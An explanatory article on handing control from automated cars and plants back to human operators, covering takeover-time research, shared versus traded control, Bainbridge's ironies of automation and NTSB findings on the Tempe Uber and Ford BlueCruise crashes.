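# Handing control back to humans in critical autonomous systems, and the case for shared control

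## What does it mean to hand control back to a human?

A handover is the transfer of control from an automated system to a person. Cars, aircraft, industrial plants and remotely operated robots all depend on handovers because their automation can handle most conditions, but a person must handle the rest. The machine can start a handover by issuing a takeover request, a signal that the person must resume control, or the person can start one by stepping in. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, were concerned about handovers decades before self-steering cars went on sale. Some of them now argue for shared control, in which the person and the machine do the task together, so the person doesn't have to be brought back to it.

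### A handover, second by second

A car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway, steering and controlling its own speed while the driver watches a film on the dashboard screen. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for such systems. It covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Roadworks ahead of the car close one lane, and its software cannot handle them.

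At second zero the sensors pick up the cones. The regulation lists road construction among its "unplanned events", so the car must issue the takeover request as soon as it detects the cones. The film stops because the on-board screens have to shut off at once, though a phone in the driver's hand stays on. The driver sees an instruction to take over, and the United Nations text requires it to include a picture of hands and a steering control. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation demands it, for instance because something blocks the way.

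Over the next few seconds the driver looks up, finds the wheel and the pedals, and starts to work out which lane is closing, how fast the traffic ahead is moving, and whether there is a lorry alongside. The car must escalate its warning by second four. If its speed has not changed, it has covered 133 metres by then.

To take control, the driver holds the wheel and steers, brakes or accelerates firmly enough to override the system. Holding the wheel is also enough if the car can confirm that the driver is attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The driver then controls both steering and speed. The regulation forbids the car from switching to a more limited mode that continuously controls either one, but it allows a corrective steering function that fades out while the driver gets used to steering again.

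If the driver does nothing, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre ten seconds after the request. It may begin sooner only if the car or the system has a severe failure. A minimal risk manoeuvre is what a machine does by itself to reach a safer state when nobody takes over. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². If it held its speed until the manoeuvre began ten seconds after the request, it has already travelled 333 metres, and it needs another 140 metres and about eight seconds to stop.

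That is about 470 metres in all, and the roadworks may be nearer than that. For a planned event, such as the exit where the automated stretch ends, the car must request a takeover early enough that it could still stop before reaching it. Roadworks carry no such guarantee, because the warning time depends on how far ahead the sensors detect them. If the cones are 200 metres away, the driver has six seconds to take over. The car must still avoid any collision it can foresee and prevent, so it may well brake hard by itself.

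The time budget is the interval between the takeover request and when the car reaches its limit. Takeover time, which many experiments have measured, runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate control action. If there is no request, takeover time starts at the critical event.

### Who watches the road, and who is the fallback

The car in this example has conditional automation, which is Level 3 on the scale from 0 to 5 in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International is an engineering body that writes standards for the car industry. Its levels are easy to mistake for grades of cleverness, but SAE defines them by role: who performs the driving task, and who is the fallback, meaning whoever has to act when the automation cannot go on. The levels that matter for handovers are these:

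| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The car | The driver, throughout | The driver, at any moment |
| 3, conditional automation | The car, under set conditions | The car | The driver, when the car issues a request |
| 4, high automation | The car, under set conditions | The car | The car |

At Level 2 the driver supervises the system and must perform the entire driving task immediately whenever the need arises, according to the role table in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. The United Nations rules on driver control assistance also leave responsibility with the driver, because the system does not completely take over the driving task. At Level 3 the driver becomes what SAE calls a "fallback-ready user", who may look away but has to respond when asked. At Level 4 a person may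 still want to drive, but safety no longer depends on it.

The border between Levels 3 and 4 is less clear than it appears in the table. According to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*, the 2021 revision of the standard clarified that some automated fallback is possible at Level 3. The slow stop on the motorway is an example.

In the SAE standard, a level applies to the feature in use at the moment, so a car can be at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 2 a few minutes later, and its driver's duties change with the level. The standard also defines a person's "role" as what the design expects of them, regardless of what they are actually doing. SAE's example is a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the car in front. This person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. We can therefore tell from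 the level who is supposed to be watching the road, but we need evidence from actual driving to know whether anyone is.

### Trading control and sharing it

The levels also do not specify whether the driver and car take turns or work together. The field takes this distinction from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated underwater machines. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times.

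The motorway handover is traded control. Control can also pass from person to machine without the person's consent, as when automatic emergency braking takes over from a driver in a time-critical situation. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, count this as traded control that the machine activates. The three disagree about whether shared or traded control is better for cars, but they agree that people use "shared control" too loosely, for almost any setup in which imperfect automation needs a human. Many of these setups are traded control, with the person monitoring while the machine does the work.

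Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, tried to stop the drift with a stricter definition. Person and robot must interact at the same time, in one cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that "either the human or the robot could execute individually under ideal circumstances". Each clause does some work. A lane-departure warning does not count as shared control, because it helps with the perceiving and leaves all the acting to the driver; the same goes for software that recommends a decision. Stabilisers fail on the last clause. Some military aircraft are so unstable that no pilot could fly them without rapid computer corrections, so although pilot and computer are active together, they are not sharing a task that the pilot could do alone. (The definition does admit exoskeletons and powered prostheses, which extend people beyond their physical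 limits. That fits a little awkwardly with the requirement that either party could manage alone.)

This leaves a fairly narrow class of systems. The most important kind in cars is haptic shared control, in which the machine applies force to the wheel, pedal or stick that the person is using. With steering, the driver and the machine both apply force to the wheel, and its resulting position steers the car. Simple versions are already sold as lane-keeping assistance for drivers who keep their hands on the wheel.

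One car can combine shared and traded control, because the definitions apply to each task rather than to the whole vehicle. In an example from de Winter and colleagues, a driver using adaptive cruise control and a steering wheel that applies guiding forces shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed. If an accelerator pedal that pushes back replaced the cruise control, the driver would share control of both. By these definitions, the fading steering support after a motorway takeover looks like a short period of shared control within a traded system.

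The one large advantage of trading control is that the person can safely attend to something else. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge this, although they favour sharing control. It is safe as long as the machine detects every situation that needs a human and gives warning with time to spare.

### What the driver has to get back

A driver who looks up from a film can have both hands on the wheel quickly and still have little idea of what is going on. The driver lacks what is usually called situation awareness, which the psychologist Mica Endsley divided into three levels (unrelated to SAE's levels). At the lowest level a person perceives the elements that matter, at the next understands what they mean, and at the highest anticipates what will happen. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a sports car at the roadside. A driver perceives that its front wheel is turned, understands that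 it might pull out, and expects to have to brake.

At the roadworks, perceiving means seeing the cones and the lorry alongside. Understanding means realising that the lorry is in the lane that is about to close. Anticipating means expecting the lorry to move over, and leaving room for it. Each step depends on the one before it, so a driver who has been looking elsewhere has to start with perceiving.

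Automation does not always reduce people's situation awareness. De Winter and colleagues point to studies in which drivers of automated cars understood the traffic better than manual drivers did, which can happen when they have a reason to stay attentive. They could probably watch and think about the traffic more because the car was doing the steering. But people have few reasons to stay attentive when a system works well.

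### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to what one would expect.

Her argument starts with the designer, who may regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and therefore automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Nobody chose these tasks because people are good at them, so they can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who has to do them.

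In practice, the operator's remaining work is to check that the automation is working and to step in, or call someone more experienced, when it is not.

Bainbridge then argues that people are badly suited to monitoring. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers had tried making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty leads her to conclude that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge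 whether they look acceptable.

Monitoring an automated system is also poor preparation for taking it over. An operator who controls a plant by hand keeps a mental picture of its state, made up of predictions and decisions already made, and this picture takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring and must act at once has minimal information to act on. Skills also fade without use, and operators have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

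The central paradox of her paper is that automation leaves the operator with a job that is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who has been controlling the process all along. Better automation makes this problem worse, because the operator steps in less often and gets less practice. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

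Much of this is reasoning, supported by a handful of experiments and anecdotes from plants, and it needs adjustment before it applies to driving. Bainbridge's operators were employees whom a company could train, and some of their plants could be left for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. She argued that a person can shut down a process that can wait several minutes, but that one that fails within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded, they should not build the plant. A motorway handover that gives the driver six or ten seconds is uncomfortably close to the fast end of that range, and the driver has usually had no training for it.

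She was not opposed to automation itself. The last part of her paper describes ways a computer can help keep the operator in control, and she insists that the operator must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Anyone designing shared control today faces the same requirement. Four decades later, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend her diagnosis from automation to training, written procedures and design, which in their view also tend to enlarge the problem they were meant to solve.

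### How a handover fails

On the motorway, the handover can go wrong even when the driver understands the request and reaches for the wheel, because the takeover time can be longer than the time budget. An earlier request would help, and so would a car that can stop safely by itself.

Neither helps a driver who does not notice that there is anything to do. Suppose the car, at Level 2, follows the old lane markings towards the cones without detecting a problem. This is a silent failure, one that gives the person no warning, and the only safeguard is a driver who happens to be looking at the road and thinking about it. Bainbridge described a similar failure in industrial plants, in which the automatic controller keeps compensating for a growing fault and so "camouflages" it until the process is beyond control. Level 3 relieves the driver of the duty to notice, but only for problems the car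 can detect.

A driver may also respond in time but misjudge what is happening. The driver could have both hands on the wheel within three seconds, then swerve away from the cones and toward the lorry. Or the driver may wait for the car to brake, not realising that the automation has already switched off. Human factors researchers call this second mistake a mode error, meaning an action that would be right in one mode of the machine but is taken while it is in another. If takeovers were judged only by response time, both would count as successful.

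## How long does a person need to take over, and how long do they get?

After a takeover request, a driver has to notice the signal, look up, move hands and feet to the controls, understand the traffic, decide what to do, start to act, and then return the car to steady driving. These stages overlap, because a driver can reach for the wheel while still searching the road. Researchers have stopped timing at different stages, so two experiments can report very different "response times" for similar behaviour.

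### Where the clock stops

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists the first four measures in the table below. The last two cover what happens after the driver's first action.

| Measure | The clock stops when the driver | Stages it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze response time | looks away from the film or phone | Noticing |
| Eyes-on-road time | looks at the road | Noticing, looking up |
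| Hands-on-wheel time | holds the wheel | Noticing and moving the hands, usually looking up |
| Takeover time | first steers or brakes deliberately | Everything up to the start of the action |
| Time to control | has finished the evasive manoeuvre | Everything up to the end of the action |
| Stabilisation time | is driving steadily again | Only what follows the takeover, when this clock starts |

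*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers measure takeover time in two ways. The standard definition ends at "the start of manual driving", which some researchers take to mean the moment the driver grips the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for a meaningful input, usually a steering angle of more than two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10%. The choice matters because getting the hands ready is close to a reflex and takes about as long in an easy situation as in a hard one, while the second measure can also include the time a driver needs to understand the situation and decide what to do.

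It can't show that either took place, though. A driver who jerks the wheel in fright has an excellent takeover time.

### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown, so it doesn't show how long a person needs to take over.

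Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways to find out what lengthens or shortens a takeover. They first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as takeovers with and without a phone in the hand. These comparisons give the best evidence of cause and effect, but each rests on only 4 to 17 studies. They then correlated 18 features of the experiments with the average takeover times across all the studies. This analysis uses far more data, but the experiments also differed in other ways that could explain a correlation.

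The last method was a statistical model that combines the two. It adds up the effects of the conditions on the logarithm of the takeover time, and includes a separate term for each study to absorb whatever was peculiar to it:

ln(takeover time) = constant + effects of the conditions + study term + remaining error

The model adds effects on a logarithmic scale, so each effect multiplies the takeover time. The baseline is a Level 3 driver who is looking at a fixed screen, hears the request, has no other traffic to deal with and must act urgently, which generally means within eight seconds. This driver takes over in 2.15 seconds. A handheld device multiplies that time by 1.26, and other traffic multiplies it by 1.20, so a driver with both needs about 3.25 seconds.

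| What changes | Average difference within experiments | Model's estimate (baseline 2.15 s) |
|---|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower | 3.43 s at low urgency |
| A device in the hand | 1.33 s slower | 2.71 s |
| A visual task, hands free | 0.29 s slower | 1.95 s without the visual task |
| Other traffic | 0.49 s slower | 2.58 s |
| A second takeover instead of a first | 1.00 s faster | Not in the model |
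| A sound instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster | 2.66 s without the sound |
| A vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster | 1.80 s with vibration added |

The differences for sound, vibration and traffic come from five or fewer studies each, so their size is uncertain. Even so, a silent light on the dashboard is a poor takeover request for someone watching a film. Getting any request saved 0.58 seconds on average compared with having to spot the hazard unaided.

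The handheld result is the one I would expect a regulator to care about most, and the mechanism is mundane.

Moving an arm back from a phone to the wheel takes longer than perceiving and processing the signal. The car in the motorway example can stop the film it is playing, but it can't make the driver put down a phone. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices at all where an urgent takeover is possible.

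The effect of practice casts some doubt on the overall mean. In 92 of the 129 studies, each participant went through several conditions, which means that many of the recorded times come from drivers who had taken over a few minutes before, whereas the owner of a reliable car might go months between requests.

Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even though some experiments compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older people process information more slowly, but they may also drive more cautiously and take over promptly when there is no rush. Two experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate had opposite results. Older drivers in dense traffic were slightly faster than younger ones (3.41 seconds against 3.52), but older drivers who had been reading were slower (4.33 against 3.61).

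### Why people act later when they have longer

Drivers take longer to take over when they have a longer time budget, so takeover time measures more than how fast people can react. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from research on ordinary braking, between a driver's ability to respond quickly and the motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors, shift in the seat and look at the traffic before they touch the controls. This is what a careful driver should do, so Zhang and colleagues end their meta-analysis by advising designers not to treat a low average takeover time as a goal in itself. Some of the fastest takeovers in the literature involved severe braking or steering.

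When drivers get more time to take over, they use only a small part of the extra time before doing so. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, included in a review by Liang and colleagues, drivers with a budget of 3 seconds took over after 2.07 seconds on average. Drivers with 11 seconds took over after 3.47, so the eight extra seconds delayed them by 1.4 seconds. With 15 seconds, the average fell to 3.08. Two other experiments in the review compared budgets of about 4 and 7 seconds and found that the longer budget caused almost no delay.

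The way researchers calculate the averages may also explain part of the pattern. A driver who has not reacted by the time the car hits the obstacle has no takeover time to include in the average. Short time budgets therefore exclude the slowest responses and make drivers look faster than they are.

### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, which may make them slower to act, but they are usually free of the boredom, alcohol and lack of sleep that slow people down on real roads.

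Liang and colleagues cite an analysis by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from field tests of automated vehicles on real roads in California. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds over all the cases, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. People who are testing a car expect it to fail, and in the meta-analysis drivers who could anticipate the request were about half a second faster, so we can't infer much from these times about an owner who is absorbed in a film.

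Zhang and colleagues suggest that the direction of the effects may carry over from simulators even if the exact number of seconds does not. People holding a phone should also take over more slowly on a real motorway, but it is much less certain how much more slowly.

### How long until the driving is steady again?

Takeover time ends when the driver starts to act, but the first seconds of manual driving can be rough. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) measured how long this roughness lasts. It analysed 704 takeover attempts from two simulator experiments, in which 58 drivers played a puzzle game on a smartphone until the car asked them to take over.

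The drivers' eyes settled on the road about two seconds after the takeover. Their steering took about eight seconds to settle, and their speed eight to ten. Heart rate took longer still, and skin conductance, a sign of arousal, had not settled when the measurements ended. Gruden and colleagues point out that eight seconds is longer than the six-second warning typical of such experiments, even without the time drivers take to respond. They would like the warning to cover both the response and the settling time.

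Their data may not support that. They counted the steering as settled once its variability no longer differed significantly from that in later intervals, and they did not compare it with the same stretch driven manually throughout. The takeovers happened at pedestrian crossings, before a complicated junction, near a school and at a parking space. Any driver would slow down or turn the wheel there, so the road probably caused some of the unsteadiness.

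Other methods give longer times. Gruden and colleagues describe experiments by Kim and colleagues in which drivers said "stable" once they felt fully in control, which took between 11.5 and 28.7 seconds on average. Gruden and colleagues also cite an experiment in which lane keeping was still worse than normal more than five minutes after the takeover. A driver can avoid a crash before feeling fully in control or keeping the lane normally, but may be poorly prepared for a second surprise.

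### The condition for a successful takeover

For the handover to work, the driver must finish avoiding the hazard before the car reaches it:

takeover time + manoeuvre time ≤ time budget

A car at 130 km/h covers 36.1 metres each second, so a time budget of 10 seconds gives the driver about 361 metres. With the mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds, the car travels 98 metres before the driver takes over, leaving 263 metres.

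If the driver then brakes to a standstill at 4 m/s², the target rate in UN Regulation No. 157 for a car stopping by itself, the car needs another 163 metres. Braking takes nine seconds, but the time budget assumes that the car keeps its speed, and at 130 km/h it would cover 163 metres in 4.5 seconds. The stop therefore uses 4.5 seconds of the budget, so the driver must start braking within 5.5 seconds of the request. The average driver does this with almost three seconds to spare.

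But takeover times have a skewed distribution. Most people respond within a few seconds, but a few take much longer. In the studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% higher than the median, the time by which half of the drivers had acted. We can estimate how long the slowest drivers take if we assume that takeover times follow a log-normal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and that ratio of mean to median. Half of the drivers then act within 2.4 seconds and 95% within 5.4 seconds. One in a hundred takes more than 7.4 seconds, and one in a thousand more than 10.7.

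The next table applies this curve to the car at 130 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s² is an emergency stop, close to the hardest a car can brake on a dry road.

| Time budget | Braking | Latest takeover that still works | Drivers who are too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 4 m/s² | 5.5 s | 4.5% |
| 10 s | 8 m/s² | 7.7 s | 0.8% |
| 7 s | 4 m/s² | 2.5 s | 48% |
| 7 s | 8 m/s² | 4.7 s | 8% |

A driver with the mean takeover time stops in time in three of the four rows. The last row is one of the three, so a designer who tested the system against the average driver would pass it there, even though one driver in twelve would not stop in time.

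In conditions where the mean takeover time is longer, takeover times also vary more, so more drivers are late than the change in the mean alone would suggest. In the meta-analysis, the correlation between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation was 0.82. If the mean rises to 3.61 seconds, the average for conditions with a handheld device, and the curve keeps its shape, the share of late drivers in the first row rises from 4.5% to about 13%.

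These percentages illustrate the argument and are not crash rates. The real rates could be lower, because drivers hurry when they have less time and many would steer around the obstacle instead of stopping. They could also be higher, because the curve doesn't include drivers who have fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages cannot show how likely a crash is or which time budget is safe.

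### Choosing a time budget

Researchers often give drivers seven seconds to take over in experiments, but the case that this is enough is weak. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers still have a poor grasp of the situation after seven seconds. The recommended times in the experiments they tabulate range from 5 to 15 seconds. After subtracting the takeover times, they calculate an average buffer of 6 seconds, the time that should remain once the driver has taken control.

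The recommendations depend heavily on which time budgets the researchers tested. In eight of the eleven experiments in the table, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, or longer. When an experiment compares only 4 and 7 seconds, a better result at 7 doesn't show that 7 is enough, because 12 might have been better still.

Liang and colleagues think a time budget can also be too long. They propose an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the budget grows, level off, and then slowly get worse. A driver who gets a request long before anything is visible may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Their review presents the curve as a hypothesis that still needs measuring, and the preferences it reports suggest different peaks. Older drivers in one experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15.

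If people differ this much, a car might do better to adjust the time budget to the driver. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026), a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, proposes that the car predict the driver's takeover time and add a buffer. To find the right buffer, Liang had 57 people take over in nine simulated situations, each with a budget of seven seconds. The situations combined three levels of traffic with three levels of a memory task.

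Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. Takeovers went better when more time remained after the driver took control, though the improvement levelled off at 5 to 6 seconds. Most drivers said they would have liked more time to take over.

Because the budget was fixed at seven seconds, the buffer depended on how quickly the driver responded. A driver who took over after one second had a buffer of six, and a driver who took five had a buffer of two. The good results at buffers of 5 to 6 seconds may therefore mean that extra time helps, or only that quick drivers in easy situations do well. An experiment that varied the budget independently could separate these explanations. The levelling-off in performance also comes at the end of the range, since a buffer could never reach seven seconds.

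The resulting rule adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. Its average error against the budgets drivers said they wanted was 13% smaller than that of a flat seven seconds. Oddly, the rule gives some slower drivers less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but one at 3.1 gets only 8.40. A smooth formula would avoid this, and Liang gives one for the drivers' preferences, 6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times the takeover time.

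No one has yet driven with the adaptive budget. It would also need good predictions, but the dissertation's most accurate model was off by about 0.9 seconds on average, even with information on where drivers looked and how much spare capacity they felt they had. More fundamentally, a car can't give the driver more time than it has. Liang limits the method to situations that the car detects well in advance, and Zhang and colleagues hope for longer-range sensors and warnings sent between cars.

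### What the rules count on

A car under UN Regulation No. 157 normally waits ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself, but the driver is not guaranteed that much time. At 130 km/h, the car reaches the roadworks 200 metres ahead in only 5.5 seconds. According to the curve above, about one driver in twenty would not have touched the controls by then, and most of the others would have had too little room to stop gently. Safety then depends largely on the requirement that the car itself avoid a collision.

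Nuclear safety analysts set a period after a fault during which they do not count on the operators to act, though the operators may well do so. The plant's automatic systems have to keep it safe until that period is over. This is close to what Bainbridge recommended for processes that can fail within seconds.

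## Why do people miss the moment when no alarm sounds?

A takeover request alerts the driver that something has changed, even if little time is left to act. In a silent failure, the driver gets no warning and has to spot the problem by watching the road.

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people are bad at this kind of watching. Psychologists have since measured how bad drivers are at it, and crash investigators have recordings that show what some drivers were looking at in the seconds before a fatal crash.

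### Attention, rarity and trust

Attention declines over a long watch. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested this in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes. The participants' only task was to spot cars that had stopped dangerously at junctions among others that had stopped safely. By the end, their detection rate was about 30% lower than at the start, and they responded more slowly. They also found the task demanding and stressful, so drivers may stop watching because the effort has tired them.

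Hazards come far more often in an experiment like this than on a real motorway, because researchers need enough of them to count. The participants therefore probably did better than they would on a real road, since people miss more hazards when hazards are rare. Two laboratory experiments on this appear in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (HIR-26-02, 2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US. When half of the road scenes contained a hazard, viewers in an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues needed only a quarter to half a second to judge 80% of the scenes correctly. When only 1% of scenes contained one, viewers in an experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. A likely reason is that viewers who keep seeing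 roads without hazards come to expect no hazard, and that expectation is nearly always correct.

Trust grows in much the same way. If a driver judges the automation only by its record, a standard estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of a failure on the next drive at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* drives without one. That is 10% after 8 drives and 0.5% after 198. This reasoning is sensible and the estimate may even be accurate, but it leaves out how bad a failure would be and whether there would be any warning, which the driver also needs to know. A clean record in daytime traffic is also poor evidence of how the automation will handle a stopped car on a dark road. Relying on it there is overreliance, which means trusting the automation more than its reliability justifies.

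In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. They caught about 33% of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about 82% when its reliability varied. People whose only task was to watch the gauges did well in either case, so the trouble came from combining a dependable machine with another task. A driver with a phone within reach in a car that steers itself faces the same combination.

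The design of the car also affects how much owners trust it. In a survey that the NTSB cites, 12% to 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's experimental software was driving, and behind the wheel sat a safety driver employed to watch the road and step in if needed. The following timeline comes from the NTSB's full investigation, published in 2019.

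| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Is looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Is looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the path, and plans to steer round her | Is looking down |
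| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the path, and holds back any action for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow the car | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | Is off | Brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers also had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

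Uber had deliberately added the one-second pause to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms, assuming that the safety driver would deal with a real emergency. The car gave no warning during the pause. An alert sounded 5.4 seconds after the first detection, only 0.2 seconds before impact. Even the fastest average takeover time in the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled was 0.69 seconds.

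The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact, and it named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency. Some months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera recorded the remaining driver, but managers rarely looked at the footage. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking whenever its own software was driving.

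This driver was paid to watch and knew she was in an experimental car. The owner of an ordinary car has less reason to expect a failure.

### Two crashes with BlueCruise

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways as long as they keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it drove into stationary vehicles eight days apart, killing three people. The NTSB found no sign in either case that the driver or the car had braked or steered before impact.

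These cars have trouble identifying stationary vehicles at speed because radar also picks up overpasses and bridge abutments. To avoid sudden braking for something harmless, Ford designed the adaptive cruise control so that above 65 mph (105 km/h) it does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Automatic emergency braking stays available at higher speeds, but it requires high confidence from the combined radar and camera data. Ford told investigators it did not expect current systems to reach that confidence at high speed in the dark.

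An engineer can reasonably accept more missed hazards in return for fewer false alarms. But the driver then has to catch the missed hazards, which are the rare events that people are worst at noticing. The owner's manual warned that detection of vehicles without tail lights was limited at night, but not that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. An owner who had watched the car slow for moving traffic every day would have had little reason to suspect this.

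The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 in the evening. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), about 5 mph over the limit, when it hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane. The Ford's driver showed no signs of intoxication and was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in his line of sight for about 12 seconds.

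The car had already alerted him twice to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each alert came after he had looked away for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for a total of one second. He looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He later told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

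An emergency stop at 8 m/s² from that speed takes about 70 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds if it doesn't brake. The driver could therefore have avoided the Honda by braking hard as late as about two seconds before impact. The second alert came early enough for him to stop, but it was only a prompt to look up and gave no information about the Honda, which the car had given no sign of detecting.

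A driver some distance ahead, who was steering and controlling her speed herself, changed lanes and missed the Honda. One driver is too few for a good comparison, but her lane change shows that the hazard was avoidable. It is unknown why the Honda had stopped. Its driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times that at which Texas presumes impairment, and the NTSB thinks this may have contributed.

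### How much was the automation's fault?

The second crash, in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m., had more obvious causes. The Ford hit a stationary Hyundai at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Hyundai's driver had stopped to help a man whose Toyota had broken down, and both of them died. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She had also used cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO.

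Her speed alone more than halved the time she had to react. The road allowed a clear view of the Hyundai from about 160 metres. At 71 mph, her speed as she approached, the car covers that distance in five seconds, and an emergency stop takes up two of them, which left her three seconds to notice the Hyundai and start braking. At 45 mph she would have had almost seven. She would probably have had less time at either speed, because another car was in front of her for part of the approach. Its driver swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers.

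A drunk driver going 72 mph in a 45 mph zone is dangerous in any car, so the Philadelphia crash alone is weak evidence about automation. But BlueCruise made it easier for the driver to keep driving badly, because it kept the car in its lane at 27 mph over the limit while she most likely used her phone. Ford sells a speed-limiting feature with the car but does not require drivers to turn it on when they use BlueCruise. Even with the feature on, a driver can set the cruise speed up to 20 mph above the limit.

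San Antonio is the stronger case for overreliance. That driver was apparently sober, was barely speeding, and had owned the car for almost 12,000 miles. Few people steering by hand at 75 mph would look at the road for only one second in five, although drivers following directions in ordinary cars also miss things.

### What a driver monitor can see

Driver monitoring systems cannot measure attention directly, so they infer it. Older systems use torque, the turning force of the driver's hands on the wheel. Torque is a poor substitute for attention because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading, and many drivers do not even keep a hand there. In the first fatal US crash with partial automation, near Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla had steered itself for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds.

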